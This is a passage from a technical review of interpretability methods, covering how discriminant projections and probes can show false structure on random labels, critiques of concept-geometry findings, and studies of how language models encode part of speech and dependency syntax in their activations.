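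With more tokens than dimensions, the points no longer collapse onto one value, but the discriminant still fits chance patterns. If n tokens have random labels from two equally common classes, a discriminant with p weights accounts for about p/n of the variation in the labels. Its accuracy on the tokens used to fit it is then approximately

Φ(√(p / (n − p)))

where Φ is the normal probability function from the previous section. At width 4,096, this gives:

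| Tokens with random labels | Accuracy on those tokens | Accuracy on new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 98% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 69% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 62% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 58% | 50% |

A plot of 10,000 training tokens would therefore show two visibly different groups even if the labels were meaningless.

### False groups in other sciences

Biologists who compare the shapes of bones often have more measurements than specimens, so they can't use ordinary discriminant analysis. Many use between-group principal component analysis instead. This method finds the axes along which the group averages vary most and plots the individual specimens on them. Unlike discriminant analysis, it doesn't correct for the covariance within groups.

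Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, tested the method on random numbers. They divided 120 simulated specimens into three groups of 40 with no true differences, using 12, 120 or 360 variables. The groups looked more distinct as the number of variables increased.

The cause is a mismatch in what the plot keeps. Three averages always lie in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot shows all the differences between them, including those due to chance. But the specimens vary in every dimension, and the plot shows only two of those. For g groups of m specimens with p independent variables, Cardini and colleagues calculate that the share of the plotted variation that lies between groups is about

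p / (p + g(m − 1))

For their three groups of 40, this share is 9% with 12 variables, 51% with 120 and 75% with 360. They also simulated three groups of 10 specimens with 80 variables 10,000 times. On average, 75% of the plotted variation was between groups, even though the data contained no real groups.

The effect was weaker when Cardini and colleagues simulated variables with the correlations found in real marmot jaws and monkey skulls, because strongly correlated variables behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The entries of an activation are also correlated, which should give some protection to plots based only on class averages. Discriminant analysis removes this protection because multiplying by the inverse covariance removes the correlations. The accuracies on random labels in the table above therefore apply whatever the variances and correlations of the activation entries.

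Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, found the same problem in partial least squares discriminant analysis, a method popular in chemistry and genetics. The method finds directions with high covariance with the labels. With two classes, its first direction is the mean difference, so using the mean difference instead of the discriminant does not prevent false separation.

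Ruiz-Perez and colleagues generated random points, labelled them at random and reduced the ratio of samples to variables from 2:1 to 1:200. The two groups became more and more separate in the plots. The error rate in cross-validation, which tests each point with a direction fitted to other points, hardly changed:

| Samples to variables | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|
| 2:1 | 53% |
| 1:2 | 53% |
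| 1:20 | 50% |
| 1:200 | 48% |

### Orthogonal concepts and polytopes

Random data can imitate regular geometry as well as separate clusters. In their work on categorical and hierarchical concepts, Park et al. found regular geometry among the vectors for concepts such as "animal", "mammal" and "bird", using unembedding vectors instead of activations. A model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the last layer's activation.

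Park et al. first centred and whitened the unembedding vectors, so that across the vocabulary they average zero and vary equally in all directions. They then estimated a direction for each concept:

direction ∝ (covariance of the concept's words)⁻¹ × (average of the concept's words)

This is the discriminant formula S⁻¹d with two changes. It measures the mean difference d from the average of the whole vocabulary, which is now zero, and computes the covariance S only from words that belong to the concept. Park et al.'s main model, Gemma-2B, has vectors of width 2,048, and most concepts have fewer words than that, so they regularised the covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method.

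Park et al. start from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to the last activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The vector must then have the same dot product with mammal words as with bird words, which makes it orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. By a similar argument, "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal" minus "animal". They represent a whole category as a polytope, a many-sided shape.

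To test this, Park et al. used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The vectors for parent concepts were close to orthogonal to the differences between child and parent, as the theory predicts, and plots of the animal categories showed the expected corners. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

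They also added the vector for "animal" minus "plant" to the last activation. This changed the log odds of animal over plant words by 5.1 on average, but those of reptile over mammal words by only −0.06. The test adds little independent evidence. The model's last step is a dot product, so the change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, and Park et al. had estimated the concept vectors from the same vocabulary.

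### The same geometry from random concepts

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report that random data give similar results. They applied the method to made-up categories, each a list of unrelated objects, and found the same orthogonality and polytopes. Polytopes also appeared when they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

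They explain the orthogonality by the whitening step, which in a space with many dimensions makes almost all word vectors almost orthogonal to one another. Once the words are orthogonal, any hierarchy will fit the theory. In the four-word model, for example, one could invent a parent concept containing "dog", "cat" and "eat", with a child concept containing only "cat" and "eat". Using simple averages, the vectors are:

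parent = (⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓)

child = (0, ½, 0, ½)

child − parent = (−⅓, ⅙, 0, ⅙)

The dot product of the parent with the difference is −1/9 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 0, although neither concept means anything.

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far too many for all their vectors to be exactly orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions. But the cosine between two random vectors in that space averages zero, with a standard deviation of only 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. We should therefore expect token vectors to be nearly orthogonal even without any semantic structure.

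The polytopes are even easier to explain, because the averages of any 17 groups of words will almost certainly be the corners of a shape that spans 16 dimensions. In the same way, three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four points form a pyramid unless they lie in one plane. Finding that the 17 part-of-speech tags form such a shape would therefore not be evidence that the model represents them as a category.

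Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy and sadness are nearly orthogonal, and they argue that opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker because joy and sadness are both emotions, and Park et al.'s theory predicts that two values of one category share that category's vector, not that they are opposites.

### What the shuffled baselines show

The final version of Park et al.'s paper, from February 2025, includes several comparisons with random data. In the most informative one, Park et al. estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and measured the other 30% along it. On their scale, words that belong to the concept should score 1 and unrelated words 0. The words used for fitting average exactly 1 by construction, so only the held-out words test the theory. The held-out words scored close to 1, but they scored close to 0 when Park et al.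 randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the words.

This result is good evidence that words with related meanings share a linear component in their unembedding vectors. The critique does not explain it, because whitening cannot make unseen mammal words resemble the mammal words used for fitting.

The baselines for orthogonality are harder to interpret. In one, Park et al. replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine was then far from zero, which they take as a sign that high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't explain the orthogonality. But pure noise would also give a value far from zero in this test. If the random parent r and the concept c are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between r and c − r is about −0.71, because subtracting r leaves a vector that points partly away from r.

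The orthogonality remained with shuffled unembedding vectors and the true parents. Park et al. explain why in an appendix. Suppose all word vectors are orthogonal and have squared length L, and a parent concept has N words. The squared length of the parent's average is L/N. The dot product of that average with the average of any subset of the parent's words is also L/N, so the parent's average is orthogonal to the difference between the two averages, whatever the words mean.

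To remove this effect, they drew a separate 70% sample of words for every concept, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines were then around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 for the real ones. The shuffled result is close to the −0.24 that simple averages predict for a child with half its parent's words. The real vectors therefore have a structure that this kind of random data lacks, but it could simply be the component that related words share, which the held-out test had already shown.

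Park et al. show no shuffled baseline for the polytope plots, so the objection to those plots stands. In the slides for their April 2025 conference talk, they present the shuffled comparisons again but do not discuss the critique.

Even the results that hold up in tests on random data are about a model's fixed vocabulary vectors, and mostly about word meanings. They don't show how a model represents the part of speech of "walk" in a particular sentence.

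### Removing word length from analogies

Discriminant analysis can also uncover a pattern that irrelevant variation hides. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms and trapezoids among the activations of Gemma-2-2b. If the model represents "capital of" as a direction, the vector from "Austria" to "Vienna" should be parallel to the one from "Switzerland" to "Bern".

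At first, Li and colleagues found mostly noise. In the early activations, the difference vectors varied most along a direction that mainly reflected the difference in length between the words' last tokens. This distorted the expected shape, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Li and colleagues then used discriminant analysis, with the type of relation as the label, to keep directions along which the vectors vary between relations and discard those along which they vary within a relation. The difference vectors then formed much tighter clusters, and the trapezoids became clearer.

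The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example where a discriminant cancelled the effect of a word's position. Li and colleagues also plotted the main direction of variation against token length and found a linear relationship, which is direct evidence that token length is a distractor. They note that other distractors were hard to interpret.

But discriminant analysis would produce tighter clusters even if the relations were random labels. Li and colleagues don't report testing this step on held-out word pairs or comparing it with shuffled labels. The paper's random baselines are for a separate finding, about groups of sparse autoencoder features that tend to be active in the same documents, and don't apply to the analogies.

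Their clusters were easier to separate in the middle layers than in the early ones, which is harder to attribute to fitting alone. The number of word pairs and the width of the activations are the same at every layer, so separation due only to chance should be about the same too. A direct test would fit the projection to some countries and capitals and check whether the vector from an unseen country to its capital falls in the right cluster.

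### Checks for a part-of-speech projection

A projection of nouns, verbs and other classes should first separate those classes on held-out tokens. The researcher fits the axes to some sentences and plots tokens from others. When there is too little text to hold some out, cross-validation can help. Cardini and Polly (2020) propose this for the biological plots in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, so that each specimen is plotted on axes fitted without it.

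Testing on held-out tokens is not enough if the same words appear in both the fitting and test sets. Suppose a text has 20,000 tokens but only 3,000 different words. At layer 0, where all tokens of a word share one vector, a plane at width 4,096 can separate any labelling of those words, provided their vectors are in general position. It will also separate new tokens of the same words perfectly, even if the words were labelled at random. Higher layers add context, but tokens of the same word may still be similar enough for much of this effect to remain. The researcher should therefore also fit the axes to some words and plot others, as Park et al. did for their concepts. This is difficult for determiners and other classes with few members, where leaving out one word at a time may be the only option.

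Shuffling the labels shows how much separation to expect from chance. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) describes a procedure for two groups. The researcher fits a direction, projects the data onto it and calculates a measure of separation, such as the difference between the group averages. The researcher then shuffles the labels, fits a new direction and calculates the measure again, many times over. If the labels are meaningless, the real labels have a 1 in 100 chance of giving a larger value than all of 99 shuffled versions. Each shuffle needs a new direction because the original was chosen to separate the real labels.

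Shuffling labels among tokens tests whether the activations carry any information about the tags, even if that information is only the word's identity. Giving each word a single random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, tests whether the real classes are easier to separate than arbitrary groups of words. With enough data, either test will detect even a tiny difference, so accuracy on held-out words is a better measure of its size.

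The projection also needs a regularised covariance. Adding λ to the diagonal changes the denominator of Fisher's criterion from wᵀSw to wᵀSw + λ|w|², so a direction with no spread among the training tokens no longer gets an infinite score. The researcher should choose λ by testing it on tokens not used for training, because the best value depends on the data. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* describes cases where a negative λ separates new data most widely.

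Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* (2022) illustrates this with body measurements of 100 men and 100 women, with the women split at random into two groups of 50. Between-group principal component analysis slightly separated the two groups of women. When the analysis used only the first four principal components, the groups of women differed less, and the accuracy of telling men from women was 75%, compared with 74% before. For part of speech, keeping too few components could hide a real distinction, as keeping only the first would in the earlier two-entry example.

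## Decomposition studies of how grammatical category is arranged in activations

If a language model encodes part of speech by adding a consistent vector, then the activations for "walk" and "work" should change in the same way when the words are used as verbs instead of nouns. A probe can be accurate even if they don't. Decomposition studies test this more directly by averaging the activations of many words or sentences and measuring how much of the difference between grammatical classes is shared across those words or sentences.

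### Separable, same direction or same vector

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) is about image models, but its definitions also suit part of speech. Two of them are stricter than linear decodability. A property is directionally linear if changing its value always moves the activation in the same direction, perhaps by different amounts. It is additively linear if the activation always changes by the same vector.

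For example, suppose that going from noun to verb moves "walk" by (2, 0) and "work" by (4, 0). Part of speech is then directionally linear but not additively linear. If the changes are instead (2, 1) and (2, −1), it is neither. But if both nouns have the same first entry, a probe that reads only that entry can still separate the nouns from the verbs.

Whether a difference carries over from one word to another can depend on the words tested. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test, but fewer than 30% of those in BATS, a larger collection.

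### A few dimensions for 45 tags

In an early study of this kind, *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for a small shared subspace instead of a single vector. They projected activations from ELMo and BERT down to d dimensions and trained a nonlinear probe on the result. They repeated this for different values of d and, for each layer, kept the smallest d that gave accuracy within five percentage points of the best.

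| Activations | Accuracy | Dimensions for real tags | Dimensions for random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first context layer | 93% | 5 | 256 |
| BERT, layer 0 | 81% | 4 | 26 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 88% | 6 | 128 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 88% | 7 | 256 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 85% | 10 | 256 |

Ten dimensions or fewer were enough for 45 part-of-speech tags. An untrained BERT needed 9 to 14 dimensions and reached only 68–74% accuracy. Hernandez and Andreas describe the encodings as low-dimensional but partly nonlinear, because linear probes did slightly worse across their tasks. For part of speech, though, a linear probe with the same number of dimensions came within a percentage point of the nonlinear one.

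These subspaces were spread over many neurons. Preserving BERT's part-of-speech accuracy took about 512 of its 768 neurons, at least with the step-by-step search that Hernandez and Andreas used. Bondielli and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also spread part of speech over overlapping groups of latents.

The result is good evidence that different words in the same class have something in common, but the tolerance of five points limits what it shows about context. Since the most-common-tag baseline gets only about 10% of words wrong, a subspace could mistag half of those words and still pass the test. A subspace that is sufficient for tagging also might not contain all the part-of-speech information in the activation.

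Hernandez and Andreas then tested whether BERT uses these subspaces. They deleted from its last layer four dimensions that distinguish kinds of noun, such as singular and plural. BERT became worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" in sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", but not at choosing the verb. The total probability it gave to nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. BERT therefore relied on those dimensions to choose the right noun form, but the test gives little evidence that it relied on them to tell nouns from other parts of speech.

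### Splitting an activation into word, class and interaction

Testing whether being a verb adds the same vector to every word requires words that occur as both verbs and nouns. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 78 such words in six collections of English text with Universal Dependencies tags. Each word occurs at least ten times in each class, and typically about 18.

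They used six models from two families. The three Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. The three OPT-BabyLM models made 20 passes through a corpus of 100 million words, chosen to resemble the language available to a child. For each word i and class c, Houghton and colleagues averaged the activations to get M[i, c], and then split this average into four parts:

M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

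Here μ is the overall average. The item effect α(i) is what the noun and verb uses of "walk" share, and the class effect β(c) is what all the verbs, or all the nouns, share. The interaction γ(i, c) is whatever remains, such as anything specific to "walk" as a verb. If part of speech were additively linear for these words, the interaction would be zero.

In the earlier example, the change from noun to verb is (2, 1) for "walk" and (2, −1) for "work". The average change is (2, 0), so the class effect is (1, 0) for verbs and (−1, 0) for nouns. This leaves an interaction of (0, ½) for "walk" as a verb and (0, −½) for "work" as a verb.

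Each average came from only about 18 sentences, so chance differences between sentences could look like an interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two halves, estimated each component in both and took the dot product of the two estimates. A real component points the same way in both halves, while chance differences cancel out on average. In simulated activations where the true interaction was 20% of the total, the method typically measured 20.3%. When there was no interaction, it detected one about 5% of the time, the expected false alarm rate.

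### How much of the difference is shared

At the last layer of every model, the item effect was by far the largest component, and the interaction was larger than the class effect.

| Model | Item | Class | Interaction | Shared part of the noun–verb difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83% | 7% | 10% | 41% |
| BabyLM 350M | 81% | 6% | 13% | 34% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84% | 5% | 11% | 31% |
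| Pythia 160M | 69% | 8% | 24% | 25% |
| Pythia 410M | 66% | 10% | 25% | 28% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67% | 8% | 25% | 25% |

The percentages are shares of squared length. The last column follows from the two before it. With two classes, the change in a word's average activation from noun to verb is

M[i, verb] − M[i, noun] = 2β(verb) + 2γ(i, verb)

The class term is the same for every word, and the interaction term averages zero across words. The shared fraction of the squared difference is therefore the class share divided by the sum of the class and interaction shares.

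The models have a shared verb vector, but adding it to a noun's representation does not produce that of the matching verb. In Pythia 1.4B, only a quarter of the squared difference between a word's noun and verb averages is common to all 78 words. Adding the shared vector to each word's noun average would therefore leave the typical distance to its verb average at √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the original. In BabyLM 125M, where the shared part is largest, the figure would be 77%.

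The weaker claim, that all words move in the same direction by different amounts, doesn't hold either. If it did, the whole interaction would lie along the class direction. Houghton and colleagues found that only 11–24% of the interaction lies in the subspace that contains the class direction and all the item effects, so at least three-quarters of it lies outside that subspace.

These shares depend on how one measures length as well as on the model. Houghton and colleagues divided each entry of the activations by its standard deviation, because a few entries with very large values would otherwise dominate. Without this step, the shared part of the difference in Pythia 1.4B rises from about a quarter to about a third, though the interaction is still larger than the class effect.

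Any nonlinear network can be expected to develop some interaction. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word's effect on the next token never depended on its class. Networks with a nonlinear layer still developed an interaction, but in the widest ones it typically made up only 0.6% of the total. The interaction in the language models is far larger, at 10–25%, but a transformer also has many more nonlinear steps that could produce one.

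### Probing without the shared direction

A small class effect could still contain all the usable information about part of speech. To test this, Houghton and colleagues deleted the shared direction, which is the mean difference between the noun and verb uses of the 78 words, from the last layer of the largest model in each family. They then trained a separate linear probe for each word to distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses, such as "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb. Each probe sees only one word, so it cannot use word identity to tell the two classes apart.

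| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 1.3B | 90% | 51% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 94% | 50% |

If nouns and verbs had differed only by a shared vector, the probes would have had nothing left to detect and would have scored about 50%.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess once the class averages are equal, because that result applies to a single classifier for all the words. In the example, deleting the shared direction leaves a difference of 1 in the second entry for "walk" and −1 for "work". These differences cancel in the average, so a single linear probe does no better than a constant guess, while a separate probe for each word succeeds. A layer that used this remaining information would have to respond differently to different words.

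The experiment shows that no single "verb direction" contains all the information in the activation about whether a word is a verb. The shared direction may still be important despite the 94% accuracy, because the same information can be available in several places, and Houghton and colleagues do not report how well the shared direction works alone.

### Context, meaning and inflection

A word's noun and verb uses also occur in different contexts. If "walk" as a noun usually follows "a" and "work" as a noun usually follows "at", traces of those earlier words in the activations would make the noun–verb difference vary between the two words, even if the model added the same verb vector to both.

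Houghton and colleagues tested this by predicting each activation from the activation of the word before it:

h_t ≈ W h_{t−1}

They fitted W on other words, so it captured only what context contributes regardless of the current word. They then calculated the interaction that W's predictions would produce. At the last layer, this predicted interaction accounted for 11–21% of the actual noun–verb interaction. Replacing W with a nonlinear network changed that share by at most three percentage points. As a second check, they applied the decomposition to the activation just before each word. The interaction there was smaller and did not grow with depth, whereas the interaction at the word itself rose from almost nothing at layer 0.

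Houghton and colleagues conclude that most of the interaction belongs to the representation of the word. The control shows that the model isn't simply copying information from the previous position. But W is the same for every word, so it can't capture what happens when attention combines a particular word with a particular context. The control also covers only the averages, not the probes. A probe for "walk" may still detect which word came before it. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it also breaks the link between label and context. A stricter test would put all 78 words into the same pair of contexts, such as "the ___" and "they ___".

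Even then, other things would change along with part of speech. The noun "train" is usually a vehicle, while the verb usually means to teach or to practise. Changing "works" from a noun to a verb also changes its number from plural to singular, but the same change to "work" does not affect number. A model that added separate, perfectly consistent vectors for "verb", "plural" and each meaning would therefore still show an interaction in this analysis.

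The results for grammatical role suggest that this matters. Houghton and colleagues repeated the analysis with 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. A noun's meaning and form usually stay the same when its role changes, and the shared part of the difference was larger, at 37–52%. Probes without the shared direction were also less accurate, at 80–84%. Houghton and colleagues suggest instead that part of speech may be more closely tied to individual words than grammatical role is, which also fits the figures.

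### Average vectors for sentence templates in DeepSeek-V3

The best recent case for partly linear encoding comes from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied it in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, using about 2,000 short English sentences in 96 templates, each a sequence of part-of-speech tags. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share a template, although they have different meanings and no words in common.

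Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence as a single vector, made by concatenating or averaging the activations of its last few tokens. For each template, they computed S, the average vector of its sentences. They then used orthogonal projection to remove the component along S from the vectors of other sentences with that template. Because S comes from different sentences, the edit tests whether a new sentence shares something with others that have the same template.

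To measure syntactic similarity, Acevedo and colleagues paired every sentence with a "twin" that had the same template but an unrelated meaning. They scored how often sentences that are close neighbours have twins that are also close neighbours, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical nearest neighbours. With joined tokens, similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. Deleting the template averages lowered it considerably. Deleting the average of a randomly chosen template usually lowered it less, but in the middle layers this also had a strong effect on the joined vectors, an effect they do not explain.

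They also trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's template and tested it on edited sentences without retraining. The table gives its accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Component deleted | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Average of the sentence's own template | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Average of a random template | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Average of the sentence's translations | 85% | 82% | 86% |

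The last row is a test of whether syntax and meaning are separate. Averaging a sentence's translations into six languages should keep its meaning and lose most of its English word order. Deleting that average made it harder to match sentences with their paraphrases but had no effect on the template classifier. The reverse test was less clear, because deleting template averages reduced the similarity between paraphrases but slightly improved a direct search for a sentence's paraphrase.

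The fall from 85% to 10% shows that the original classifier depended on the template averages, which is evidence for a shared linear component. It does not show that the edit removed nearly all the syntactic information, because the edit uses the correct label to decide what to delete and can leave a trace of that label. Suppose two templates have the averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sentence with the first template is at (1, 0.2). A classifier that picks the larger entry gets it right. Deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.2), so the classifier now picks the wrong template. But the exact zero in the first entry still reveals the right one, and a nonlinear classifier could recover the label by finding which average has no component left.

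The projection also removes however much of S a sentence contains, so it tests whether sentences share a direction rather than a vector of fixed length. Subtracting S itself would be closer to a test of additive linearity, but Acevedo and colleagues avoided this because it can make sentences look more similar than they were. When two sentences contain little of S, subtracting it from both gives them a new component in common.

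Together, the syntactic and semantic averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues think their linear method probably captures only part of syntax and meaning, so they conclude only that both are partly encoded linearly. They also studied versions of Pythia 6.9B saved during training. In that model, the syntactic averages alone accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, well before the semantic averages peaked.

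### Local geometry

A shared vector describes where a class lies in activation space but not what shape it has. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, studied the shape of the space around words of each class in four models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which nearby activations vary. If k_B neighbours lie within some distance of a word and k_A lie within a fraction τ of that distance, the dimension is

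d = log(k_A / k_B) / log τ

For example, if halving the distance reduces the number of neighbours from 80 to 20, the dimension is 2. If it reduces the number to 10, the dimension is 3.

The dimension rose and fell through the layers, and generally peaked earlier for determiners, pronouns and prepositions than for nouns and adjectives. Vallisa and colleagues also tracked whether each word kept the same neighbours from layer to layer. They gave a classifier only these measurements for each word. With all four models combined, it distinguished function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when they shuffled the measurements. It identified which of seven classes a word belonged to 53% of the time, compared with 17% after shuffling.

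Adding the same vector to every verb could not produce all of this, because it would move the verbs together and leave the distances between them unchanged. The differences in dimension also make it less plausible that all classes have the same covariance, as linear discriminant analysis assumes. But they are not evidence against a shared vector, since a class can have both its own location and its own shape.

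Vallisa and colleagues go too far in concluding that local geometry encodes grammatical role independently of word identity. In a document of 1,000 words, "the" may occur 50 times and a typical noun once or twice, so many determiners have copies of the same word nearby. The classifier could be detecting how often a word is repeated, and shuffling the measurements does not control for this. Vallisa and colleagues also write that grammatical role is most linearly decodable where the dimension is lowest, but the classifier behind this claim predicted the medical specialty of research abstracts, not part of speech.

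### Reconciling a strong shared component with a weak one

Hernandez and Andreas, Houghton and colleagues, and Acevedo and colleagues all find a component that different words or sentences of the same class share, but their results differ on how much of the category it carries. In DeepSeek-V3, a classifier fails almost completely without this component, while in Pythia 1.4B, probes for individual words still reach 94%.

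Much of this disagreement comes from what each study compares. The sentences in the DeepSeek-V3 study contain different words, so a template's average includes everything that typical nouns have in common, even features that would appear in word representations that ignore context. Syntactic similarity was already high in the first layers, before the model had done much processing. Houghton and colleagues hold the word constant, which removes these shared features and leaves only what changes when the same word switches class. Their result is the better guide to how a model represents the part of speech of "walk" in a particular sentence. The DeepSeek-V3 result is closer to what a probe encounters in ordinary text, where most words almost always belong to one class.

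Acevedo and colleagues kept the classifier they had trained before the edit, whereas Houghton and colleagues trained new probes afterwards, which could learn to use whatever information remained.

The models also differ greatly in size, but the results from the smaller ones don't suggest that "verb" becomes a more uniform vector with scale. The shared part of the noun–verb difference shrank as models grew in the BabyLM family and stayed roughly level in Pythia. It was smaller in Pythia, which was trained on far more text, but the two families also differ in other ways.

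A component's share of the activation may also understate its effect on the output. Houghton and colleagues repeated their decomposition on each model's scores for possible next tokens. In all six models, the shared part of the noun–verb difference was larger in the scores than in the activations, rising from 25% to 35% in Pythia 1.4B and from 41% to 57% in BabyLM 125M. The last step of these models therefore gives the shared verb vector more weight than its length in the activation suggests.

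## Experiments on syntactic structure beyond part of speech

To show that a language model encodes syntax, a researcher has to recover something that part-of-speech tags leave open, such as the difference in structure between these two sentences with identical tags:

- He opens the box with a knife.
- He opens the box with a lid.

In the first sentence, "knife" attaches to "opens", because the knife is the tool. In the second, "lid" attaches to "box". The template averages that Acevedo and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3 can't capture this difference, because each template is a sequence of tags.

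A dependency tree records the difference as links between words. "Opens" is one link away from "knife" but two from "lid", because the path to "lid" goes through "box".

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in activations. Their structural probe is a matrix B, fitted so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

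where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' activations and ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. The fitting minimises the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in the training sentences. A single B has to work for every sentence.

A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. If "opens" is at (0, 0), "box" at (1, 0) and "knife" at (0, 1), the squared distance from "knife" is 1 to "opens" and 2 to "box", as in the tree. In the other sentence, "lid" would be at (1, 1), at a squared distance of 1 from "box" and 2 from "opens". In general, the squared distances match the tree exactly if every link adds a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others.

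To get a tree from the distances, the researcher joins all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that exact distances determine the tree, apart from the direction of its links. Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by the share of true links it recovered in newspaper text:

| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Fixed ELMo word vectors | 26.8% |
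| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first context layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Nearly half of all links join neighbouring words, so 82.5% is less impressive than it sounds. But fixed word vectors do very badly on this task, whereas the word alone is enough to tag about 90% of words with the right part of speech. Training also removes over 40% of the errors that a probe makes on an untrained layer the size of ELMo's. Giving B more than 64 or 128 rows brought no improvement, although BERT-large has a width of 1,024. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the space that B picks out the "syntactic subspace".

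*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes the original probe as a linear distance function, but only the map B is linear. The probe then squares the result, so it doesn't show that links are linearly decodable in the sense used for part of speech, where a weighted sum gives the answer. A transformer could still use something similar. The squared distance expands to

‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)

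and the last term is a dot product of two linearly transformed activations, which is also how an attention head scores how much one token should read from another.

### Adding the type and direction of each link

"The cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" have the same undirected tree, with both nouns linked to the verb, so a structural probe can't identify which noun is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the direction of the vector between two linked words carries this information. Its polar probe keeps the distance objective and adds a second one. After multiplication by B, the difference vectors for two links should be parallel if the links have the same type, such as subject or object, and perpendicular otherwise.

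To classify a new link, the probe compares its vector with the average vector V_c for each type c:

type = the c with the largest |cos(B(hᵢ − hⱼ), V_c)|

The sign of the cosine then shows which of the two words is the head, the word that the other one depends on.

Using sentences that were not in the probe's training data, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type were better aligned than two links of different types, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

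| Vectors compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Activations without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50% |

The 80% for unprocessed activations is probably due in large part to part of speech, as Diego-Simón and colleagues point out. If nouns form one cluster and determiners another, every vector from a noun to its determiner points roughly the same way. Distinguishing subjects from objects is a better test because both relations link a noun to a verb. The polar probe separates these too, but word order could help, since English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it.

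The untrained model's 50% is suspiciously low. Even random layers preserve much of a word's identity, which should be enough to recognise many links between "the" and a noun. The low score may therefore be partly due to a failure to fit the probe.

A stricter score counts a link only if the probe finds it and gets both its type and its direction right. At layer 16, this score was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. In Llama, the polar probe's score was about 90% higher than the structural probe's, and the polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions.

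### Accuracy falls with distance and depth

Average scores on ordinary text don't reveal which links a probe gets wrong. In a later study, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained both kinds of probe on web text, using layer 16 of the same three models, and then tested them on about 80,000 constructed sentences. They varied the number of nested phrases or clauses from one to three. With two, the sentences look like this:

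| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

They also separated subjects from verbs with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". This increases the distance without adding a noun that the probe could wrongly label as the subject. A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points.

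Accuracy also fell with depth, the number of links between a word and the root of the tree. In ordinary text, the probes did no better than unprocessed activations on links at depth 10. But the distance between linked words seems to matter more than depth. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but are adjacent, and the probes identified their link more often than the outer ones.

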